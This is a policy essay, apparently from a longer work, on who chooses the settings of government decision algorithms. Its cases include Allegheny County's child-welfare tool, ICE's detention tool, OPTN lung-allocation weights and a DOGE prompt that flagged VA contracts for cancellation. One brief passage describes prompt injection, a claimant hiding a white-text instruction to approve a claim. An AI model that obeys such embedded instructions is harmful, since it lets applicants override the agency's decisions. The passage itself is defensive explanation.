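The developers would ideally have predicted harm itself. In Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), they explain that this would require records of children whom the authorities had left alone after a first call. No such records existed, since the county had investigated about half of the calls. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to use as the target, because only 21 children in almost five years had died or nearly died more than 50 days after a call. Confirmed maltreatment also had no meaningful definition in neglect cases.

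The team therefore chose two substitutes, both measured over two years. The model predicted another call for children the county did not investigate, and placement in foster care for those it did. The team chose foster care placement because it reasoned that child protection workers remove a child only when they are seriously worried. The county later stopped using the prediction of another call because, as Allegheny County DHS (2024) explains, a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

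But the authorities themselves decide on placement, so the model will reproduce any past tendency to separate some kinds of family too readily. The developers tested the score against records from a children's hospital. Of the children with the highest score, 3.14 per cent had been there because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18 per cent of those with the lowest. The difference was much smaller for accidental falls, at 5.25 per cent against 3.79 per cent. This is good evidence that the score tracks real danger, but it doesn't show how many of the removals were justified.

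The county now says on its website that the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". A parent who read only that page would not learn that the model predicts removal. Risk is also not the only possible target. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) summarises research consistently finding that child welfare algorithms focus on the risk of maltreatment and overlook families' strengths.

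The researchers chose the variables for which the computer calculated weights. They built more than 800 variables from records of earlier calls, jail, juvenile probation, welfare and mental health treatment. They then discarded those with a low t-ratio, a measure of how clearly a variable's effect can be distinguished from chance. The cut-off was 1.6 in the first round and 2.2 in the second, and in footnotes the researchers called both "rather arbitrary". In the end, 112 variables remained.

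Screeners had also made such choices before the tool existed, but less visibly. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that before 2016 screeners could look up a family's records, but the county gave them little guidance on how to use the information and could not tell whether they had looked. In effect, each screener applied their own unrecorded weights. With the tool, a research team chose the weights and wrote them down.

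The county was more deliberate about race, deciding that it could be an input only if it substantially improved the predictions. The researchers built the model with and without race, and both versions put 49 per cent of the fatal and near-fatal cases in the mandatory group. With race as an input, Black children made up 56 per cent of the mandatory group and 15 per cent of the low-risk group. Without it, the figures were 51 and 19 per cent. The researchers recommended leaving race out, and warned that other inputs, such as criminal history, would still carry some of its influence.

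### From a probability to an investigation

The model estimates each child's probability of removal. The developers ranked past cases by probability and divided them into twentieths, so a child who scores 20 would have ranked among the riskiest 5 per cent of those cases. The authorities remove fewer than half of the children who score 20. The screener receives one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score.

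The county set the cut-off for mandatory investigation. The developers say it was meant to capture as many deaths and near-deaths as possible, because these were the "greatest priority for leadership within the County". That aim alone would have made investigation mandatory for every referral, so someone must also have decided how many investigations were too many. In the first version, 24 per cent of past referrals fell in the mandatory group, and about 78 per cent of the children in that group had not gone into foster care within two years. Many of their families may still have needed help, so an investigation would not always have been a mistake, but the figure gives some idea of the trade-off the county's leaders accepted.

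A "mandatory" investigation is a default that a supervisor can override. By 2024, a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 produced a "high-risk protocol" alert instead of a number, and the software preselected an investigation. It preselected the option not to investigate if every score was 12 or lower and every child was at least seven. An earlier version of this low-risk rule had required scores below 11 and no child under 12. Changing these cutoffs enlarged the low-risk group without any change to the model. Allegheny County DHS says its leadership drove such changes, with contributions from front-line staff and data analysis.

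The county's review of research cites interviews in which screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different details to find out. The review also describes seven discussion groups with a total of 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and managers of non-profits. They were mostly negative about such tools and asked, among other things, for affected families to have more say in how agencies use them. The county thought their concerns about its tool did not appear justified.

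### The audit and the replies

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union tested what would have happened if the developers had chosen differently. They used weights from the version in service in 2021 and data the county had supplied on calls from 2010 to 2014.

The auditors first looked at household scoring. If a call concerns a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings who score 10 and 18, a screener who saw only the alleged victim's score would see a 5, but the county's rule treats the whole family as high risk. When the auditors scored children individually, Black and other families had similar shares of most scores. Under the household rule, 33 per cent of Black households were high risk, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Differences in the number of children did not account for the gap.

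The auditors then retrained the model without juvenile probation records, which 27 per cent of Black households and 9 per cent of other households had. The developers had judged the model by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Without the probation records, AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. It fell by the same amount when the auditors instead dropped every variable that marks people permanently, such as ever having been in the county jail or eligible for public benefits.

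The models are so close in accuracy that the choice of data is a policy decision. Removing the permanent markers did not eliminate the racial gap in recommended investigations, which narrowed from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points for calls involving five or more people. The audit covers an older version of the tool, although the ACLU team believed that several of the same choices still shaped its successor. The county had not responded to two requests for comment when the audit appeared.

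The county defends the tool as a whole by comparing it with screeners working alone, who had investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. These figures are based on the assumption that the model rates risk correctly. Erin Dalton, the department's director, argued in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that nobody should have to make about 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

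In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), Allegheny County DHS also agreed with its ethics reviewers that passing over the most accurate way of predicting risk would be ethically troubling. This is a weak answer to the audit, since dropping the disputed data made almost no difference to accuracy. The developers had not treated accuracy as decisive either, because for the first version they rejected decision-tree methods that they described as often more accurate. They did so partly because these methods make it harder to understand why a family received a high score.

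The developers have better evidence on race. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, studied 93,650 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a neglect referral if it involved a Black child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points. A county-commissioned evaluation by Stanford researchers compared about 20,000 children referred after the tool's introduction with about 31,000 referred before it. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant.

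These findings are compatible with the audit. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the tool with screeners working alone, whereas the ACLU team compared it with other ways of designing the same tool. The tool could have narrowed the racial gap and still left it wider than individual scoring would have.

The county still uses the tool. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes it, reports that in spring 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who say the county took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are all people. The couple's lawyers say a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county maintains that caseworkers never see the score, and the judge has not decided who is right.

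### What an official's approval covers

Officials could answer the critics that they chose the system's values by approving it. Approval may well be enough under the federal rules on delegation. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls it a fallacy to rely on someone who reviews results after others have fixed the objectives and weights. His main example is a hypothetical city, but the real cases suggest that how much an approval counts depends on what the official saw before approving.

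Allegheny County had two versions of the model to choose from on race, with figures for how each would sort Black children, so whoever approved one was choosing between values. In Wisconsin, by contrast, nobody involved in the litigation could establish how the software used gender. The official who signed that contract authorised the vendor's choice rather than making their own.

Household scoring falls in between. The developers say they and the county debated at length how to present the scores, and the county already required staff to assess every child in a home. But the developers generally reported accuracy for individual children, while screeners would see one result per household. When the ACLU team measured performance by household, it sometimes found lower accuracy and more false positives. An official who approved the tool based on the published figures was therefore judging a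 different output from the one staff would use.

The ethics reviewers had a similar difficulty. They explain in their analysis (Allegheny County DHS, 2018) that they relied on two papers the developers wrote in February and March 2016. Their approval could cover the plan in those papers, but not the cut-offs that county leaders changed later.

Santoro would use procurement to control these choices. Legislatures would set basic limits, agencies would turn them into rules for each use, and vendors would have to show how their systems followed those rules before winning a contract. Agencies could also require vendors to show officials at least two versions of any disputed setting, with the effects on different groups, as Allegheny County's researchers did for race. Officials could not review all 800 variables this way, so someone would have to pick the few settings worth their time, and the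 developer would be best placed to do that.

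## Must the public have a say when the settings change?

A system's settings can change after an official has approved them, as the cut-offs in Allegheny County's screening tool did. In the United States, an agency generally has to consult the public about such a change only if the law counts it as a new rule.

The distinction between rules and individual decisions goes back to two tax disputes in Colorado. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city had to give a hearing to people it had charged a special tax based on their individual circumstances. Seven years later, the Court refused a hearing to people who objected to an across-the-board tax, reasoning that it was "impracticable that every one should have a direct voice" in a rule that covered so many people.

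People subject to a general rule now have a different safeguard, called notice and comment, which requires the agency to publish a draft and consider comments on it. Federal law exempts interpretations of existing rules, general statements of policy, and rules about an agency's own procedure. Without these exemptions, an agency would have to seek public comment even on a new filing system. But an agency can present a new threshold as internal procedure, and outsiders rarely know enough about it to object.

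Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems combine rulemaking with individual decisions but give people the safeguards of neither. At the invented ministry, the program that stops the mother's payment applies the same logic to all 10,000 families. She can ask for a hearing, but Citron expected hearing officers to presume that the computer was right. An expert witness might persuade them otherwise, but under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the benefit of extra procedure against its cost. Decoding a program is expensive, so a court would probably refuse to order it for her case alone, even if the same work would correct thousands of others.

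She also had no say in the logic, because programmers change the substance of rules when they translate them into code. Colorado's benefits system ran on more than 900 rules that had never gone through notice and comment. According to Calo and Citron, it cut off breast cancer patients' medical cover by applying income limits that no law authorised, and made staff ask applicants whether they were beggars. It also denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which broke Colorado law.

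Most of these errors were accidents. A comment period on Colorado's written policies would not have caught them, because they arose later, during programming. Citron therefore wanted officials to inspect the code for faults instead of relying on individuals to bring challenges. Agencies also change policy through software on purpose, and the case for asking the public first is stronger when they do.

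### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain or release the migrants they arrest. The program is meant to estimate whether someone will abscond or endanger the public. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first to obtain and publish its method, and concluded that political preferences drove the scoring. In 2015, ICE removed the program's option to recommend bond, according to records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and reported by The Intercept (2020).

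On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the "release" recommendation from its risk assessment tool. The tool could still recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reported that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it made the change to fit an executive order by President Trump. The order called for an end to "catch and release". An elected president had set the general policy, but the order did not tell ICE how to configure its software.

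Because the change was sudden, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) could compare decisions made before and after it. Releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent, so about 50 more people were detained for every 1,000 decisions. Officers could still order release against the tool's advice, but they followed its detention recommendations almost as often as before. When they ordered release, their supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

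In July 2018, the NYCLU asked ICE for its records on the change, and it later went to court to get them. A 2020 lawsuit over detention in New York ended in a 2022 settlement that required ICE's New York City office to drop its policy of releasing almost nobody, according to Daily Kos' *ICE's New York City office forced to stop secretive no release policy*. The settlement covered one office, although ICE used the tool nationwide, and it did not resolve whether ICE should have consulted the public in 2017. Talbert (2026) still treats that question as open in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*.

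### The disability software that blocked a line of reasoning

Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, is more interested in a subtler change at the Social Security Administration. Staff who make the first decision on a disability claim must use the agency's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. The software takes them through the five-step test in the agency's regulations, one screen at a time, with required fields. It then produces a standard written explanation, which becomes a key part of the record if the claimant appeals.

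With version 9.0, the agency reconfigured eCAT to stop staff from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The rule belongs to a set of guidelines that combine a claimant's remaining physical capacity with age, education and work experience. It covers people who can still do heavy work and generally supports refusing the claim. The agency announced the change in an internal message and did not change the regulation.

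Whether the new configuration changed the law depends on what the regulation already allowed. If staff had been misapplying Rule 204.00, the configuration enforced the regulation and may have protected some claimants from wrongful refusal. A comment period would then only have delayed the correction. If the regulation did let staff rely on the rule in some of those cases, the agency had in effect amended the regulation.

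Talbert cites no court ruling on the change, and his argument suggests why there might not be one. Judges review the written explanation that eCAT produces. When the software rules out a line of reasoning, the explanation doesn't mention it, so a judge couldn't tell whether the examiner rejected the argument or was never able to make it. As Talbert acknowledges, the ICE case is easier to argue, because the agency there removed an outcome and not just one line of reasoning that led to it.

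### Arkansas loses, then issues the rule again

Arkansas courts have ruled on public notice. The state's Department of Human Services used its home-care algorithm in a programme that served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018).

Seven residents sued in January 2017. One of them, Michael Yarra, had lost a leg and used a wheelchair, and the department had cut his weekly care from 42 hours to 33. According to the plaintiffs' own figures, in the opinion reproduced by the Caselaw Access Project, 47 per cent of people lost hours and 43 per cent gained them. A judge temporarily stopped the department from applying the new method to the plaintiffs, and the state's highest court upheld that order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

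On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given adequate public notice before using the algorithm, and barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the department proposed an emergency rule that same week that would let it keep using the algorithm without public notice.

Kevin De Liban, the residents' lawyer, said there was "no emergency except that DHS wants there to be one". A disability rights group pointed out that the department could have held a proper comment period at any time in the sixteen months since the lawsuit began, and that it had suggested this in 2017, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018). Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt for "willful defiance".

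In April 2019, the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding 5–2 (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). The emergency rule used the same method as the rule Griffen had blocked, but the court held that the department had obeyed his order because it had adopted the new rule properly under the emergency provision of the state's procedure law (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). By then the department had issued another rule, and Griffen's court had lifted its ban (Arkansas Supreme Court, *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019).

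The residents had won on procedural grounds, so the ruling gave them no right to a better formula. An agency that loses such a case can usually adopt the same settings again with the correct paperwork. The ruling still had some value because it forced the department to publicly defend a system that its own officials did not understand.

### When does a setting become a rule?

Talbert proposes that agencies treat a software design as a possible rule when it meets all three of these conditions: officials are required to use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests; the design limits the legally permissible lines of reasoning across cases; and it shapes the official record that courts review. Agencies would then have to disclose the design's main features and check whether important changes need notice and comment.

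To keep this manageable, Talbert exempts minor changes to the interface, the workflow or a threshold, as long as they neither alter the available reasoning nor "materially affect outcome distributions". A blanket exemption for thresholds would be too broad.

Suppose the ministry lowers its threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 and wrongfully stops 280 more payments. That effect is material, so the exclusion doesn't apply. But the change does not obviously meet Talbert's conditions, because it doesn't limit anyone's reasoning. The caseworker sees the same screen and can make the same arguments for releasing a payment. Because the main test is about reasoning and the exclusion is partly about outcomes, a threshold change can have serious consequences without satisfying either.

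ICE could have exploited this gap by keeping the "release" recommendation and lowering the maximum risk score that qualified for it until releases fell by half. That would have kept as many people in detention as Hausman found, but every option would still have appeared on the screen.

Talbert also doesn't say how large an effect must be to count as material. The ministry's new threshold changes the result for 700 of 10,000 claims, or 7 per cent, but it raises the number of families who lose their payments from 300 to 1,000. An agency that wanted to avoid a comment period would quote the 7 per cent. It could also move the threshold in several small steps.

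The condition about the official record means Talbert's test might also miss some of the systems that are hardest to challenge. Citron found that some benefits systems kept no trail of the facts and rules behind their decisions, so their design shaped no record that a court could read.

A test based on outcomes would be simpler. Before changing a setting, an agency would rerun last year's cases and count how many people would get a different result. If the number exceeded a limit fixed in advance, the agency would have to consult the public. The test would cover both thresholds and missing options, but it would also require consultation on some harmless corrections, and somebody would have to choose the limit.

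### Setting weights in the open

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which the federal government oversees, matches donated organs with patients in the United States. Since March 2023, it has ranked people waiting for a lung by a composite allocation score out of 100. Each time lungs become available, a computer scores every compatible patient, and the organisations that recover organs are supposed to offer the lungs in order of score. The OPTN publishes the score's weights, including these from its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

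| Factor | Weight from 2023 | Weight since 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology that makes a match harder: blood type, antibodies and height, weighted equally | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having once donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency, based on distance from the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

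To help set the original weights, the OPTN ran several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers how much each factor matters to people from the choices they make instead of asking them to name a percentage. Valapour and colleagues report that these rounds gave 15 per cent to biology and 20 per cent to patient access, which combines the points for children and past donors. The OPTN's lung committee, made up of clinicians and community representatives, then asked for further analysis. The final policy raised the weight for patient access to 25 per cent.

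The committee's proposal was open for public comment from 3 August to 30 September 2021 and went to the Board of Directors on 6 December (OPTN, 2021). The association of organ procurement organisations, AOPO, approved of giving half the points to survival. But it said the case for doing so depended on the quality of the modelling, and asked for a critical review once the score was in use.

That was sensible advice. People with blood type O can normally receive only type O lungs, which suit almost everyone, so they face more competition for fewer lungs. The first version of the score gave them too few points to offset this. In September 2023, after about six months of use, the OPTN corrected the points for blood type to 5 for type O, 2.24 for type B, 0.30 for type A and none for type AB. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, found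 that fewer people died on the waiting list under the new system but that type O patients were still at a disadvantage.

### Two patients and one weight

Two invented patients show how much a single weight can matter. Ruth has blood type O and is waiting at a hospital 600 nautical miles from a type O donor. Paul has blood type A and is waiting 50 nautical miles from the same donor. Both are adults with the same prognosis, and neither earns points for height, antibodies or past donation.

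Let x be the share of the next year that a patient can expect to survive without a transplant. The points for urgency are

weight × (25^(1 − x) − 1) / 24.

For both patients x is 0.5. Since 25^0.5 is 5, each gets 4/24, or one sixth, of the available points. The formula is curved, so the points rise faster as the outlook worsens. Both can expect to live through 80 per cent of the five years after a transplant, so each gets 80 per cent of the points for post-transplant survival. On the OPTN's current distance scale, Paul gets 98 per cent of the points for placement efficiency and Ruth gets 65 per cent.

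| | Ruth, efficiency at 10 | Paul, efficiency at 10 | Ruth, efficiency at 15 | Paul, efficiency at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Survival after transplant | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Placement efficiency | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| Total | 35.7 | 34.3 | 37.3 | 37.8 |

With placement efficiency weighted at 10 per cent, Ruth leads by 1.4 points. At 15 per cent, Paul leads by 0.5 and gets the offer first, although neither patient's health or location has changed. Their order reverses when the weight passes about 13.7 per cent. The real change is larger than these figures show, because the OPTN replaced its distance scale at the same time. Under the old scale and the old weight, Ruth would have led by 3 points.

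One pair of patients is weak evidence of the effect on everyone. In the OPTN's simulations, a weight of 15 per cent barely altered the overall transplant rate for people with type O. But someone still has to decide whether a shorter flight should count for more than compensation for a hard-to-match blood type, because simulations cannot settle that question.

### An emergency that took five months

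The increase to 15 per cent came about very differently from the way the original weights were set. Organ procurement organisations sometimes skip the ranking and offer an organ to a patient lower down, often to avoid a long series of refusals. They placed about 15 per cent of lungs out of sequence in 2024. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, linked the rise in out-of-sequence placements to the new scoring system, which had spread offers over more hospitals and longer distances. On 16 October 2025, the Board asked the lung committee to consider changing the points for distance, according to an OPTN (2025) summary. The Board also postponed a further improvement for type O patients until the committee had considered that change.

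The committee met on 17 November to review simulations. With a weight of 15 per cent and a steeper distance scale, lungs would travel about 100 nautical miles less, and the top 25 places on a typical list would include patients from 14 hospitals instead of 16. Deaths on the waiting list would rise slightly, though within the margin of error. Very short patients, who already wait longer and are mostly women, might be disadvantaged further.

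Some members doubted that distance was the problem. One pointed out that each hospital has an hour to answer a first offer and then half an hour for each patient, so working through the top 20 places could take at least 11 hours wherever the hospitals were. When a patient representative warned that a new policy's effects on patients were uncertain, HRSA's representative replied that out-of-sequence allocation had affected one in five organs the year before and about 90 per cent of patients on the waiting list.

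Twelve members voted to leave the weight unchanged and keep monitoring, according to the OPTN's 2025 summary of the meeting. The committee's vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on a change. Nine picked the 15 per cent option and three abstained. Three days later, the Board adopted that option by 30 votes to 2 as an emergency action, which allowed the Board to act before consulting the public. The resolution in the OPTN's Board summary required a comment period to follow within six months of the change taking effect.

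Patient groups objected. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and its allies asked when the public could comment, and how the decision had taken account of the lung committee's experts, whose advice it appeared to override. The ISHLT (2026), an international society of heart and lung transplant specialists, strongly opposed both the new weight and the emergency route. It argued that out-of-sequence offers rise whenever organs go to a wider area, with or without a composite score, as happened with livers in 2020 and kidneys in 2021. This doesn't hurt the Board's case much, since the Board was trying to narrow the area. The society has a better argument in the timing, because out-of-sequence lung offers had already fallen back to their earlier level by the day of the vote.

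Supporters of the change thought the fall might not last. Board members worried that organisations were behaving well only because HRSA was watching. Thomas Kaleekal, who attended the November meeting as a committee member, later strongly supported the change in a comment on the OPTN's 2026 consultation page, calling any departure from the list inequitable to the people waiting.

Urgency is a poor explanation for why the OPTN changed the weight before consulting the public. The new weight took effect on 7 May 2026, 168 days after the vote. The comment period in 2021 lasted 59 days, so the OPTN could have held one of the same length while it prepared the change and still had more than three months left. According to the OPTN (2026), the consultation opened on 20 May, almost two weeks after patients' scores changed.

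### What a comment can change

In other cases, consultation can cause harmful delay. If a score is wrongly keeping people from a transplant, some could die while officials spend two months taking comments, so it makes sense to correct the score first. An expiry date is then a better safeguard than a promise to listen to the public, because the change lapses unless officials decide to keep it. The Board's emergency resolution includes an expiry date.

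People who comment are also unlikely to be typical of those affected. By late June, nearly 350 people had used the Lung Transplant Foundation's online tool, which offered a ready-made letter that took about a minute to send. That total reflects how well the foundation organises and is a poor guide to how many patients agree with it. Patients like Paul, who would gain from the new weight, had no particular reason to write in, since nobody knows in advance how close the next donor will be. In Arkansas, where 43 per cent of people gained hours and 47 per cent lost them, even a vote of those affected could have gone either way, and the count would not have shown how severe the cuts were.

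Officials are supposed to weigh the reasons in public comments, though, rather than count the comments, so one good reason can matter more than 350 copies of a letter. But outsiders need information to give good reasons. The OPTN's page inviting comments listed the old weights as "current", with a note elsewhere that the changes were already in effect. According to an OPTN (2026) summary, board members were still asking in June for a public dashboard of out-of-sequence offers for each organ, and HRSA was still building it.

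People can make a clear moral argument about the weights without knowing how the OPTN converts nautical miles into points. One anonymous commenter wanted to keep 25 points for survival on the waiting list and give past living donors more than 4.7, because they had taken a personal risk for someone else. The weights have to add up to 100, so more for donors means less for somebody else, but the commenter didn't say who that should be, and an open comment form doesn't require it. Asking people to choose between patients makes them face that tradeoff, which is a good reason to gather preferences that way before drafting a proposal.

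Notice and comment obliges an agency to consider objections, but the agency can still reject them. The lung committee's twelve votes did not bind the Board either, even though they came from its own specialists. The specialists did influence the details, because the Board took their fallback option and stopped at 15 per cent, the level above which the simulations showed waiting-list deaths rising. The comment period closed on 3 July 2026. The new weights expire in May 2027 unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces them.

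## Who controls what goes in: the data and the written instructions?

Whoever controls a system's inputs can alter its results without changing a weight or a threshold. For example, the OPTN publishes how many points a lung patient gets for blood type and distance, but a patient whose hospital enters the wrong blood type will still get the wrong score.

Whoever writes a form's question about earnings decides what "earnings" means. Suppose the invented ministry pays no child allowance to a parent who earns more than $1,500 a month. The mother usually earns $1,200, but overtime brought her March pay to $1,800. If she must report what she earned last month, she enters $1,800 and loses the allowance, but if she must report her monthly average over the last three months, she enters $1,400 and keeps it.

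Changing the form can make a learned model's scores wrong even when every answer is true, because the model was trained on answers to the old form. If the ministry switches from asking for monthly earnings to asking for a three-month average and doesn't retrain the model, the model will treat the average as one month's pay.

Someone also has to be able to correct the record. If the mother's employer reports her overtime twice, a caseworker can override the result, but the false figure stays in the tax data and may stop her payment again next month. In the United States, the Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents ask a federal agency to amend an inaccurate record. Agencies must also generally verify a computer match between databases and notify the person before cutting benefits based on it, but neither protection lets her change what the form asks.

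*The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) counts at least 55 automated systems that the British government has used. It argues that the inputs setting these systems' decision-making parameters get far less scrutiny than legislation does. It proposes requiring an impact assessment before the government deploys a system, and adding audits to the duty of candour, which obliges public bodies to be open with a court that is reviewing their decisions. Such an audit would come too late to prevent the decision the claimant is challenging, but it may be the first time anyone outside the agency learns what data the system used.

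### When the official reads a summary

Language models can read whole case files, so they can also control what reaches the official. Nevada planned to use a Google service to help decide appeals over unemployment benefits. The model would recommend a ruling based on the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee would sign or revise it. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) reports that the state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee could not read the transcript in that time, so they would mostly be judging the model's account of the case.

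Pasquale compares this with *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that First Nations women held sacred. The law required a minister to consider people's representations, but the minister had relied on a summary. The court held that this was not enough, because the minister was considering "someone else's view of them". Pasquale accepts that no minister can read every page of a 700-page submission, but thinks the decision-maker should personally consider the arguments that might decide the case. American courts put more emphasis on whether an agency can explain its decision. An agency can pass that test more easily with a language model, which can produce an explanation for either result.

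### Five layers of instruction

The text that a government language model works from has several authors.

| Layer | Who controls it | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Nobody outside the developer, except for what it publishes |
| Vendor's standing instructions | The company that sells the service, often the developer | The vendor, and sometimes its customers or the public |
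| Agency's standing instructions | Agency staff or their contractor | The agency, and outsiders if it publishes them or a court orders disclosure |
| User's request | The official at the keyboard | That official, and colleagues if the system keeps logs |
| Case documents | Applicants, companies and other agencies, plus whoever selects or shortens the files | Anyone with access to the file |

Training influences a model's answers much as written instructions do. Developers reward some answers and discourage others, which changes the model's learned parameters. If an official uses a word like "essential" without defining it, the model applies the meaning it learned in training. Developers also generally train models to put the developer's rules above a customer's instructions, and the customer's instructions above the user's.

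Models are supposed to treat case documents only as evidence, but they sometimes follow instructions hidden in them. For example, a claimant could add an instruction to approve the claim, in white type, to a letter to the ministry.

The vendor can change its own instructions while the agency's stay the same. In May 2025, Grok, a public chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions and started publishing those instructions. An agency using such a service for casework might notice only that its results had shifted.

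### How a prompt chose which contracts to cancel

In February 2025, President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, the job went to Sahil Lavingia. He was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. ProPublica reported that Lavingia had no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March and wrote a tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. The tool used OpenAI models to label contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them.

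Lavingia published the script. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, quotes the prompts at length. The script ran each contract through the model twice. The first pass extracted facts such as the supplier and the price, and the second classified the contract as "munchable" or not. Both passes received only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

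Two lines in the instructions had the most influence on the results. One classified a contract as munchable if it was "multiple layers removed from veterans care", and the other if in-house employees could easily replace the service. Nearly every justification the model produced mentioned some form of "direct patient care", and for a third of the contracts it flagged, one reason was that staff could do the work.

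The first line contains the value judgment that bedside care in hospitals matters and the services supporting it are expendable. The model applied this judgment to contracts for internet service, which it described as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". Yet the standing instructions also said to spare computer infrastructure that directly supported patient care, while a later list classed "healthcare technology management" as expendable. Nobody at the VA had specified how to resolve this contradiction, so it was left to the model.

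The second line depended on facts that the contracts did not contain, namely how many employees there were and what other work they would have to stop doing to take over a service. Lavingia acknowledged that the VA had a hiring freeze, and the administration wanted to cut about 80,000 of the VA's nearly 500,000 staff. Coglianese, who has defended government algorithms on legal grounds, told ProPublica that the prompt seemed to be based on the assumption that contracts were "almost inherently wasteful". He thought many of the listed services were cheaper to buy, and that providing them in-house could take staff away from patients.

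The cut-off at 10,000 characters made things worse. One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model wrote "not found" in every field, then labelled the contract munchable because it had no evidence of "direct clinical support". The prompt exempted maintenance of critical medical equipment but gave no instruction for cases where all the information was missing, so in effect the missing information counted in favour of cancellation.

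The model also made cruder errors, such as valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values. The model also flagged many audits that the prompt had explicitly exempted.

DOGE staff revised the prompt after seeing mistakes, but ProPublica found that every correction based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that the tool wasn't "aggressive enough". Correcting only these omissions has much the same effect as lowering a threshold, because the list gets longer and the wrongly flagged contracts stay on it, but the change doesn't appear as a number in the code.

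The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia passed the list to VA employees and said nobody cancelled anything "without human review", and the VA says contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times. But reviewers may have had little information to work with. Shortly before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to save a contract had to justify it in 255 characters or fewer.

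ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Some of them might have been cancelled anyway. The VA put its total cancellations at nearly 600, whereas Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655, according to ProPublica. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate. The published prompt is therefore good evidence of how its wording shaped the list, but not of how much the list determined which contracts were cancelled.

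### A yes-or-no question about the humanities

DOGE gave a chatbot even less information to work with at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship. In April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful in May 2026, and her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how DOGE used ChatGPT.

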